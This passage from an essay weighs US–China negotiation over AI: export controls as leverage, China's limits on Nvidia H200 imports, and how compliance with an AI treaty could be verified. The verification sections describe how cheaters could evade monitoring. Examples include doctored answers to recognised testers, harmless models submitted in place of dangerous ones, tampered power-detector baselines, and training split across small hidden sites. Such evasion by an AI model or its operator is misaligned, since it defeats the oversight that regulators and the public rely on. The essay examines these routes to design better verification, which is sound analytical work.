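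Research gives this idea only partial support. Ghosn and Bayram report that some studies find hawks have the advantage in making compromises, while others find doves do. They also cite an experiment by Stillinger and colleagues in which Americans were more likely to endorse a disarmament plan when they thought Reagan had proposed it than when they thought the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had. The experiment shows that people judge a plan by who proposes it, but it compares an American with a foreign adversary, not a hawk with a dove.

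Their own experiment offers a slightly better comparison. Among participants who read only the plain refusal, support was a little higher when the senator who changed his mind was a Republican, the party Americans generally consider more hawkish, than when he was a Democrat. The difference could be due to chance. Average support after the Republican's reversal was still on the positive side of the scale, so a hard line doesn't appear to rule out a successful change of course. The dehumanising version hurt the Republican more than the Democrat, which suggests that any advantage a hawk has depends on using restrained language.

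The evidence from American politics in 2026 is also mixed. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, according to Transformer. Amodei is harder to attack that way because he wants to stop all sales of advanced chips to China, but Leavy still called his slowdown plan a gift to China, and Trump rejected a slowdown. A common enemy does not reliably unite Americans either. The South China Morning Post reported on an online study during the 2020 crisis with Iran, in which a shared external threat did not reduce conflict between Republicans and Democrats and made Republicans trust Democrats less.

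A hawkish reputation also helps only with the American side of a negotiation. If Americans think less of a plan because it comes from Moscow, Chinese officials may think less of one from Amodei, who has spent years trying to keep chips out of their country. Amodei cannot sign a treaty, so his reputation is useful only if he uses it to support politicians who can. His best opportunity is probably the ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, which he already thinks both countries could accept. He could defend a specific text to the officials who trust him on export controls, and they would find it hard to dismiss him as soft on China.

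## Do chip restrictions make China more or less willing to negotiate?

A hawk may help persuade Americans to accept an agreement with China, but China must also agree to it. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps advanced chips from it. Whether this is a sensible way to bargain depends on the purpose of the restrictions.

A government can restrict trade with a rival for denial or for leverage. Denial means keeping certain goods from the rival because it would be dangerous with them. The government intends the restriction to last as long as the danger does, and the restriction can succeed even if the rival never changes its behaviour. Leverage means withholding goods to get something in return for them. It works only if the rival believes the restriction will end if it gives way and continue if it doesn't.

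A chip restriction can both deny a rival chips and serve as leverage until the rival offers a deal. The government then has to choose between lifting the restriction, which gives the rival access to the chips, and keeping it, which gives up the leverage.

### What would Anthropic have left to offer?

Anthropic argues mostly for denying China chips. Chhabra told the Senate that chips should be restricted because they could let China catch up, and that reason would still apply after China had signed a treaty on biological weapons. Amodei would keep the restrictions even while seeking cooperation, so his position offers China no relief from them either.

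His 2024 plan for a coalition of democracies came closer to using chip restrictions as leverage. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, quotes his proposal that the coalition isolate its worst adversaries until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". China could in principle end the restrictions by joining, but the CCP is unlikely to change how it rules in exchange for chips.

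To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a limit on the pace of AI would take away growth and military power worth 10 to China and add safety worth 6. China would refuse. If the United States also offered chips worth 8, and Chinese leaders saw a 50% chance of getting them, the offer would be worth 4 to China, just enough to make the deal worth signing. If the United States kept its chip restrictions, something else would have to make up the missing 4.

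Amodei's proposals suggest several things the United States could offer China. One is the benefits of AI in medicine and science, but new drugs would probably reach China through ordinary trade anyway, so promising them would add little. Another is safety technology, such as methods for testing and controlling models, which would make an agreement easier for China to keep. But offering it would give the United States little leverage, because careless Chinese AI endangers Americans too, so the United States could not credibly threaten to withhold the methods.

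American restraint is more valuable to China, because China cannot slow American companies by itself. But it is a concession only if the United States would go faster without an agreement. Amodei wants American law to slow companies down in any case, so China would get some of that restraint without conceding anything. He could still offer to continue the slowdown after the American lead is gone, when companies would otherwise speed up under his own rule.

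The United States could also promise not to tighten the controls. This would keep the current controls in place without requiring the US to sell China more advanced chips, and there are signs that Beijing would value it. But Amodei is asking Congress to pass three bills that would tighten the controls, so he could support such a promise only after they passed or if he gave up some of them.

### Does a longer lead bring more influence?

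Defenders of the restrictions reply that the United States doesn't need to offer chips, because the restrictions preserve its lead and the lead gives it influence. Anthropic's May paper describes a lead as "a fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states. The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects a longer lead to bring "greater leverage in international negotiations" as well as more time to manage the risks.

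IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and a lead of about eight months. The American advantage in producing compute is larger, at 50 to 100 times, but Chinese companies make up part of the difference by buying, smuggling or renting American chips. IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the advantage in compute to well over 100 times. Together with action against distillation and model theft, the controls might extend the lead to more than two years in the best case.

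A lead could give the United States influence over China because a country's bargaining power depends on how it would fare without a deal. As the gap widens, China's prospects without an agreement get worse and the United States can more easily wait. China might then accept terms that it would have rejected as an equal.

This argument holds only if signing would improve China's prospects. Suppose, in the invented example, that Chinese leaders put the harm they expect from an unrestrained American lead at 5. An agreement that prevented all of that harm would more than make up for the missing 4. But if the United States kept the same lead and the same freedom to use it, signing would prevent none of the harm, so the lead would give China no reason to sign. The defenders' argument therefore works only if the United States also offers something, such as limits on what it does with its lead. Amodei's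 wish to keep that lead "as large as possible" makes such an offer harder to believe.

Events in November 2026 give the defenders some support. The United States announced new restrictions on rented computing power on 16 November, and three days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting still included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought China needed to "stop this spiral of additional export controls" and saw Trump as its best chance of doing so. Pressure had not driven Beijing away, but the pledge committed China to nothing specific, and Beijing had other reasons to be friendly, such as wanting to extend a trade truce.

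Any influence the United States gains from its lead in compute may also be short-lived. IFP says that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a Chinese lab with a tenth of the compute could repeat today's American training runs in about a year. IFP concludes that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread to China whatever the United States does, and that Chinese companies may then face the same risks as American ones. This is a reason to begin talks while the United States still leads.

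### Sanctions between rivals

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner gives reasons to expect little from economic leverage over an adversary. He argues that governments judge economic coercion partly by how much future conflict they expect. A government that expects conflict is eager to impose sanctions, because it will accept some economic loss to weaken a future opponent. But the same expectation makes the target resist, because any concession will strengthen its opponent and may invite further demands.

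Allies worry less about either danger, so they concede more when a partner threatens them with sanctions, but governments threaten allies less often. Paradoxically, governments are keenest to use sanctions where they achieve least. Drezner supports this with statistical tests and case studies, including Russia's pressure on other former Soviet republics in the 1990s. He also compares the two Koreas. South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s under pressure from its American ally. North Korea agreed to freeze its programme in 1994 in return for promised reactors and fuel oil, but the deal later collapsed.

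The United States and China plainly expect future conflict. If Drezner is right, Washington will therefore keep its chip controls even if they win no concessions, and Beijing will make only small concessions even if the controls hurt. A ban on AI help with biological weapons might be a small enough concession, because it would hardly change the balance of power, but a limit on the speed of AI development would be too large.

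His theory is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to pressure China into an agreement than for Anthropic's main argument, since denying China chips doesn't require it to concede anything. The theory also only partly applies to a mutual limit. When both countries give something up, China's loss isn't necessarily the United States' gain, and China would have less reason to fear that signing had weakened it for the next dispute.

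### Does Beijing want the chips?

For chip restrictions to give the United States leverage, the Chinese government must also want the chips. Chinese AI companies clearly do. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Chinese government is much less eager, as its treatment of Nvidia's H200 shows.

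Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials hoped a supply of older chips would slow China's drive to make its own. Chinese companies ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each, or roughly $54 billion in total. But in January 2026, Chinese customs told agents that the chips could not enter the country, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), citing Reuters. Chinese officials told companies to buy them only if strictly necessary.

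By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had received any. Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) quotes Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, as saying that Beijing wanted to keep its companies' investment "focused on their own domestic industry". In August ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each. China's planning agency approved every purchase separately and made the companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November, when about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

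Beijing let some chips in because Chinese manufacturers could not make enough. Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese companies increasingly run finished models on domestic chips but mostly still need Nvidia's to train new ones. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* describes a leaked transcript in which Liang tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and got 16,000, or 8 per cent. He reportedly put Huawei's total output for the year at about 750,000 chips, to be shared among all Chinese AI companies, and expected the shortage to last around three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. Beijing still held back the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which equalled four-fifths of Huawei's annual output by number if his output figure is right.

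Critics say the controls drove China towards self-sufficiency. Anthropic answers that Beijing began its Made in China 2025 plan and its state chip fund years before the controls. That shows Beijing wanted independence anyway, but the controls gave Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei. They also limit how much Huawei can make, because Chinese manufacturers cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate that China's best AI chips were falling further behind America's, largely because of the controls. The restrictions have probably made China more determined to produce its own chips but, for now, less able to.

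Lifting the controls might not reverse that determination, since Beijing turned chips away when Washington offered them. It may have been bargaining, though. TradingPedia reports that even people close to the decision were unsure whether China wanted to protect its chipmakers or gain an advantage in talks. Either way, H200s look like a weak incentive for China to accept a safety agreement. China would probably concede more for Nvidia's best chips or the machines to make its own, but those are what Anthropic most wants to withhold. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, but China may need them less by then.

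Nobody has yet tested whether China would trade safety commitments for chips. The conditions that Financial Express lists for H200 sales include a cap on quantities, checks on buyers, tests of the chips and a 25 per cent tariff. None of them required the Chinese government to do anything about AI safety.

### Smuggled and rented chips

China also has less reason to make concessions for chip access that its companies can get without an agreement. The White House claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on some of Nvidia's best chips, which it rented through data centres in Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that other banned Nvidia chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

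The rule of 16 November was meant to close this gap. Voice of America's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* explains that suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 such chips provide. Suppliers also need licences to export these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. If officials can enforce the rule, it will make the restrictions more effective and any legal access more valuable to China.

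The rule worked poorly as leverage, however, because the United States attached no demand to it. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, thought that a scandal surrounding Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had prompted the rule. If so, nothing China did about AI safety could have prevented it. Beijing also complained that the rule broke understandings between the two governments. If it believes that, rightly or not, it will put little value on an American promise to relax the controls later.

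### Retaliation through rare earths

China has used its own export restrictions more flexibly. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for semiconductors and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's chip curbs and puts China's share of the world's primary gallium production at 99 per cent. China added controls on seven rare earths in April 2025 and widened them that October. After Trump and Xi reached a truce in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended the measures for a year.

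The Cairo Review lists such retaliation among the harms of the chip controls. This is only partly right, because Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) links China's April controls to Trump's tariffs. But China can use the same threat in any dispute. NDTV reports that Xi used rare earths to make Trump back down from triple-digit tariffs and to block a proposed rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under American sanctions.

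Beijing has used its minerals ban as leverage. It suspended the ban as part of a bargain and gave the suspension an expiry date, so Washington has a reason to keep its side. On 24 November 2026, eight days after the new chip rule, China extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Defenders of chip restrictions can point out that Beijing did not retaliate at once. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told Voice of America that the extension was only for two months and that China still banned exports to American military users. Rare-earth shipments were also still far below pre-trade-war levels, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*.

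Retaliation may also lead the United States to use its leverage on something other than AI safety. If Washington relaxes a chip rule to keep rare earths flowing, it cannot relax the same rule again in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. Anthropic cannot decide which issue Washington puts first. Daniel Remler, who took part in the first official US–China talks on AI in 2024, told NDTV that leaders have to weigh AI against every other issue between them, including rare earths and the war in Iran.

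### Do the restrictions discredit safety talks?

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that if the United States wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls. He added that dialogue on sensitive technical issues requires mutual political trust. If Beijing treats the removal of export controls as a firm condition, Anthropic's support for those controls rules out the agreement the company wants.

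The Cairo Review goes further, arguing that American policy has blocked progress on an international safety regime and will continue to do so. The record since the United States imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022 doesn't support so strong a claim. The two governments held their first talks on AI in May 2024. American and Chinese companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul that year, and China presented a new network of AI safety organisations in Paris in February 2025.

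China gave up little in doing this, so we can't tell from the record whether it would accept a limit that required a larger sacrifice while the controls remained. Jiang's condition may also be an opening demand, since negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get. The controls harm talks about shared dangers less than the critics claim. They may do much more harm to the chances of agreeing on a speed limit, which would require China to stay behind in a technology that the United States is already trying to keep from it.

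### Fear of a closing window

The most serious warning is that restrictions could lead to war. Bauschard warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan before the American lead becomes permanent, and cites in support a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine. Taiwan matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips, including those Nvidia designs. Chip restrictions might also reduce what China would lose if war stopped TSMC's production, since China would already be cut off from its best chips. The Cairo Review adds that the United States or China might consider cyber or military attacks on the other's data centres.

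For this to happen, Chinese leaders would have to believe that an American company was close to a decisive breakthrough, that China could not catch up afterwards, and that force would stop it. They would also have to prefer risking war with a nuclear power to coming second in AI. It would be hard to believe that force would work, because seizing or blockading Taiwan would cut off new chips but leave American companies with the chips and models they already had. Neither Bauschard nor The Cairo Review offers evidence that Beijing thinks this way, and The Cairo Review doubts that Chinese officials have thought through the idea of a decisive advantage. China's plans to spread AI through industry also suggest that its government expects a long competition.

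Still, even a small chance of such a war matters a great deal, and Anthropic's policy would make Chinese leaders more likely to hold two of the beliefs. Amodei says publicly that AI has begun to improve itself, and he wants the American lead to be as large as possible. If AI did improve itself and the American lead grew, Chinese leaders would have more reason to think that time was running out.

The defenders' case and the closing-window argument both assume that China fears falling far behind. Defenders expect this fear to make China negotiate, while critics expect it to make China dangerous. Who is right probably depends on whether China can see an acceptable agreement. A government that expects to lose the race can agree to a limit that protects it if its rival offers one. Otherwise, it can only accept its position, spend more on catching up or use force. The United States therefore has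 a greater need to make a credible offer as it widens its lead.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The defenders' case would be stronger if Washington tightened the controls and China then accepted a specific AI safety commitment it had previously refused. It would also be stronger if China offered to discuss limits on AI without asking for chips in return, or if Huawei failed to meet demand for several more years. The critics' case would be stronger if Beijing broke off AI talks and named the chip rules as its reason, or if it made a commitment that required it to give up something important soon after Washington relaxed the rules. Rapid growth in Chinese chip production would also favour the critics, because it would end whatever bargaining power the restrictions provide.

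A summit pledge of greater cooperation is weak evidence for either side, since both governments can make one whatever they intend. January 2027 may offer a better test. The trade truce expires on the 10th and the minerals suspension on the 27th, and China has threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule. If China cuts off minerals but continues the AI talks, it is probably treating safety separately from chips, as Anthropic hopes. If it suspends the AI talks as well, Jiang's condition will look much more genuine.

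## How could a US–China agreement on AI be verified?

Even if China wanted an agreement, neither government would trust the other to keep it, because a country that cheated on a limit could overtake one that complied. IFP concludes from nuclear arms control that countries often won't sign an agreement until they can verify it. How hard an AI agreement would be to verify depends on what the two governments promise.

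### What a cheater would hide

A promise to report AI accidents requires the least work from inspectors. If an accident affected anyone outside the company, the victims might reveal it. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. An accident that stayed inside a company would come to light only if someone who worked there spoke up. But a government that hid one would gain little beyond avoiding embarrassment, so imperfect checks might be good enough.

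Companies have more to gain from cheating on shared tests for biological and cyber risks. A company could submit a harmless version of a model for testing and use a more dangerous one itself. Inspectors can test any model that is open to the public, as the US government did with DeepSeek's models. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests miss models used in secret, and that a dishonest company might recognise the testers and give them doctored answers. Inspectors therefore also need to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company runs.

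If an agreement limited large training runs, a side that cheated would be hiding something very valuable. It could train a model in a secret data centre, or disguise the training as permitted work in a known one. But frontier training takes thousands of advanced chips and several months, so inspectors could look for the chips, the building, the electricity use and the staff.

A limit on AI-driven AI research, such as Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement, would be the hardest to check. Designing a successor and answering customers' questions both involve inference (running a finished model), and a model could do both on the same chips in the same building. An inspector would have to know what the model was working on and how much it had sped up the research, which is difficult even from inside a company. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's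 claims about automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that staff surveys on such questions rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would be easier to check than a speed limit. Inspectors would need to know which model was running on a company's research computers and when the company had finished training it, but not how much the model had helped with the research. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* includes a similar claim in its list of what verification equipment might one day prove: that the model a company uses for internal research is a particular one that has passed certain tests.

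### Counting chips

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking a country's declarations and detecting undeclared activity. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models are what the country says they are and pass the agreed tests, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A country that cheats will choose the violation least likely to be detected, so even excellent inspections of known sites are worth little if hidden ones are easy to build.

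The search for hidden sites would start with tracking AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system in which inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies can make the necessary parts and equipment. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They believe that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today.

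Inspectors would also have to find the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could name the companies that owned 15.7 million. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Further work could trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for.

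Researchers broadly agree on the basic method. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. One of the seven, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, is also one of only three that would put inspectors in chip factories. Those inspectors would be essential in China if the country came to rely on its own chips.

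### Finding hidden data centres

A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place next to a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

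Electricity records are also better at revealing large data centres than small ones. Data centres use power steadily day and night, which makes large ones stand out. By one estimate, there are only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the world, few enough for inspectors to examine each one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest of these. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests also using infrared images, which show waste heat, and customs records of important components.

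These methods work less well against a government that is trying to hide its data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that can generate that much, so a government could keep such a site off the public grid. New chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as those from the year before. At that rate, the same computing power would need about 32 MW in three years and less than 10 MW in six. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a site on the seabed, a question researchers had hardly studied.

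Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest of these would be hard to hide. Satellites are therefore most useful for a treaty that limits only very large projects. A draft treaty that Scher and others published in 2025 would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. That threshold is about 600 times smaller than the smallest cluster satellites can reliably find. Inspectors would have to enforce such a low limit mainly by tracking chips and listening to informants.

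### A violation spread over several sites

Suppose a government spreads a forbidden project over several hidden data centres, and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding each one within a year. They then have a 0.7 chance of missing any given site. If the chances are independent, they have a 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, chance of missing both of two sites. In general, if inspectors have a chance p of finding each of n sites, their chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives that chance for some invented values of p.

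| Chance of finding each site | 1 site | 3 sites | 5 sites | 10 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 30 per cent | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 50 per cent | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

Inspectors need to find only one site to expose a violation, so even weak detection can be effective against a large project if missing one site makes them no more likely to miss the next. That assumption is doubtful, because one government would probably hide all its sites in the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that its method of concealment works perfectly, and that otherwise inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of finding each site. Their average chance of finding each site is then 30 per cent. If detections were independent, five sites would all escape about 17 per cent of the time, but in this case they all escape about 51 per cent of the time. With ten sites, the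 chance is still about 50 per cent.

Inspectors can reduce this problem by using methods that fail for different reasons. An engineer who works at a site hidden from satellites can still report it. This is why Baker and colleagues want six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

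The table's figures also hold only if adding sites doesn't make each one harder to find. But if a cheater has a fixed number of chips, adding sites makes each one smaller, and smaller sites may be harder to find. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would all escape detection about 3 per cent of the time if inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of finding each. If the cheater used 100 sites with 1,000 chips each, and the chance per site fell to 2 per cent, they would all escape 13 per cent of the time. In this example, using 100 sites instead of ten helps the cheater avoid detection once the chance per site drops below about 3.5 per cent. It would also require more staff and slow the connections between chips, making the forbidden project less efficient.

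### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are computing without learning a company's secrets. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this. Features built into the chips could keep a record of their work, network taps could copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure power use. Inspectors could add some versions of the taps and sensors to existing chips. Built-in features could give the most detail, but the country that makes a chip might leave itself a way to falsify the record. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could probably get around all three until researchers make substantial progress.

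The most encouraging new results come from monitoring the power that chips draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. The detector was trained only on permitted work and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the chip's operator tampered with the original recording of permitted work, the detector could miss hidden training while appearing to function normally.

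One chip running a small model is far from the scale of a frontier data centre. If each of 10,000 chips had a probe with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine the readings or monitor only a sample of chips.

A single meter for a whole data centre would be simpler. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data. During training, power use rises and falls about once a second, as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. The detector caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. The best disguise tested hid up to 13 per cent of runs for a full day. In small-scale tests, however, that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get the same result, so even a successful disguise can make cheating much slower. Other equipment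 with a similar rhythm also triggers the detector. At the day-long test's false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, inspectors watching 500 data centres would get a false alarm about every two days.

Both detectors look for training among other work, so neither would be much help against a company that used a finished model to do forbidden research, which is inference. Inspectors would need evidence of what the model was doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors can later check it against what the company declared. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system on a rack of H200s that repeats some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has a government-funded team attacking its equipment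 and publishing the results, including failures. The developers themselves described both projects, so the attack results will be better evidence than their optimistic claims.

IFP says that none of these technologies is mature and that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on them. The equipment is expensive for a university but not for a government. A modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. Chinese companies ordered about $54 billion worth of H200s, so the two governments could easily afford much more of this research.

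### Inspectors, whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

The methods that could work today rely mostly on people. IFP thinks a reliable agreement now would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest giving inspectors continuous access to the chips, backed by tamper-proof cameras, and switching off any hardware whose work inspectors can't verify.

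This complicates Amodei's case against a pause, which he rejects partly because compliance would be so hard to verify. He is right about hidden sites, but they are a problem for any limit. At a known site, inspectors can check that chips are off much more easily than they can check that research is going at an agreed speed. IFP warns that without better technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". The pacing Amodei prefers therefore requires more technical progress than the pause he considers infeasible.

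Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could have human intelligence of this kind working in less than a year. A large secret project has many potential informants. If 200 people knew about one and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be about a 13 per cent chance that nobody reported it. But a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well such programmes would work. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation would need protection from the Chinese state, probably through a secret way to make the report and a safe country to go to.

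Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, which Amodei calls the "key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can require them to remove information in narrow categories, including customer data and details of model architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

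Evaluators with this access can read internal documents and question staff, so they are better placed than any power meter to detect whether AI is doing forbidden research. METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic. When it reviewed the company's claims about automated research, it said that Anthropic's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The main weakness is that there are too few evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Evaluators also can't see a project that the company or its government keeps elsewhere.

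### Do chip restrictions make cheating harder to detect?

Chip restrictions make Chinese cheating easier to detect by keeping the number of advanced chips in China low. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 9 per cent of the 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China, and other projects would probably notice the shortage. China would find American cheating harder to detect, and a larger American lead in chips would make it harder still. If the United States has about three-quarters of the world's frontier chips, as it does of compute, a cluster of the same size would take less than 1 per cent of its stock.

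The restrictions also encourage smuggling, and smugglers avoid leaving the records that inspectors would use. The Supermicro case involved $2.5 billion worth of servers, enough to hold tens of thousands of chips. One successful scheme of that size could supply a data centre in the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors cannot rule out.

A Chinese company that meant to obey the treaty might still hide smuggled chips, because declaring them could expose its suppliers to prosecution and the company itself to American sanctions. China's first declaration would then be incomplete, and inspectors who found an unregistered data centre could not easily tell whether its owner was breaking the treaty or only American export law. The United States could offer an amnesty for chips that China declares by a certain date. That would give inspectors a much better count, but it would reward the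 smuggling that Anthropic wants the government to stop.

A separate Chinese supply chain would be a bigger problem in the long run. The plan to track every new chip depends on a few companies, most of them in countries friendly to the United States. If Huawei makes 750,000 chips a year, as a leaked estimate suggests, diverting 5 per cent of them would give a secret project 37,500 chips a year. Inspectors could prevent this by counting chips at Huawei's factories, but only if China let them in. The restrictions worsen the problem by giving Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei.

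Selling China more chips could therefore make verification easier if the chips came with monitors. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could reliably check how buyers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. It would also know where those chips were and how they were being used, which it doesn't know about smuggled chips. But current monitors are not reliable enough to justify giving up export controls, and Amodei wants to keep the best chips out of China regardless of what Chinese companies promise to do with them.

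Hostility also makes inspections riskier for China. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies target Chinese regulators, AI executives, company computer systems and chipmakers, and use what they learn both for verification and for enforcing export controls. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably worry that an inspector who counted Nvidia chips in a data centre would also help American prosecutors trace their suppliers. Inspections reveal some secrets even between countries on better terms, but this risk comes directly from the chip restrictions. The two governments could agree to use inspectors' findings only to judge compliance with the treaty. Anthropic could support that rule without dropping its support for export controls, although American officials might find it hard to ignore evidence of smuggling.

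On balance, the restrictions probably make a treaty easier to verify as long as China still depends on foreign chips and smuggling is limited. This advantage will shrink as Huawei produces more chips, which is another reason to register chips early.

### Would evaluators in American companies reassure Beijing?

Chinese officials would probably learn something from METR's reports, but would not treat them as proof. METR is an American organisation that Anthropic chose, and the officials have no way to confirm what it saw. If METR reported that Anthropic had broken a promise to slow down, they would find the report convincing because it embarrassed an American company. A report that Anthropic had kept its promise would be much less convincing to an official who already thought the plan was designed to hold China back.

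Anthropic's work with the American government also makes an agreement harder to verify. If Anthropic has placed engineers with the National Security Agency, as the reports from June said, Chinese officials will want to know whether the government is using stronger models in places METR can't enter. METR couldn't find that out through employee-like access at Anthropic.

Anthropic seems unlikely to accept the obvious remedy, which is to let China choose some of the evaluators. They would work inside the company, and Anthropic won't even sell ordinary access to Claude to companies under Chinese control. The US government would be just as doubtful about evaluators whom the Chinese government had picked for DeepSeek, especially since Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel companies to help the intelligence services.

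Evaluators from countries that both governments trust might be acceptable if they answered only narrow questions, such as whether a company had observed its waiting period. IFP describes a more ambitious version in which an AI inspector would examine a company's secrets, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting model, and nobody has yet shown how they could. In the meantime, METR's work at Anthropic can show which questions an outsider can answer from inside an AI company and how much access that takes. American and Chinese negotiators would need to know this before writing rules for their own inspectors.

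## How did the United States and the Soviet Union limit arms while they competed?

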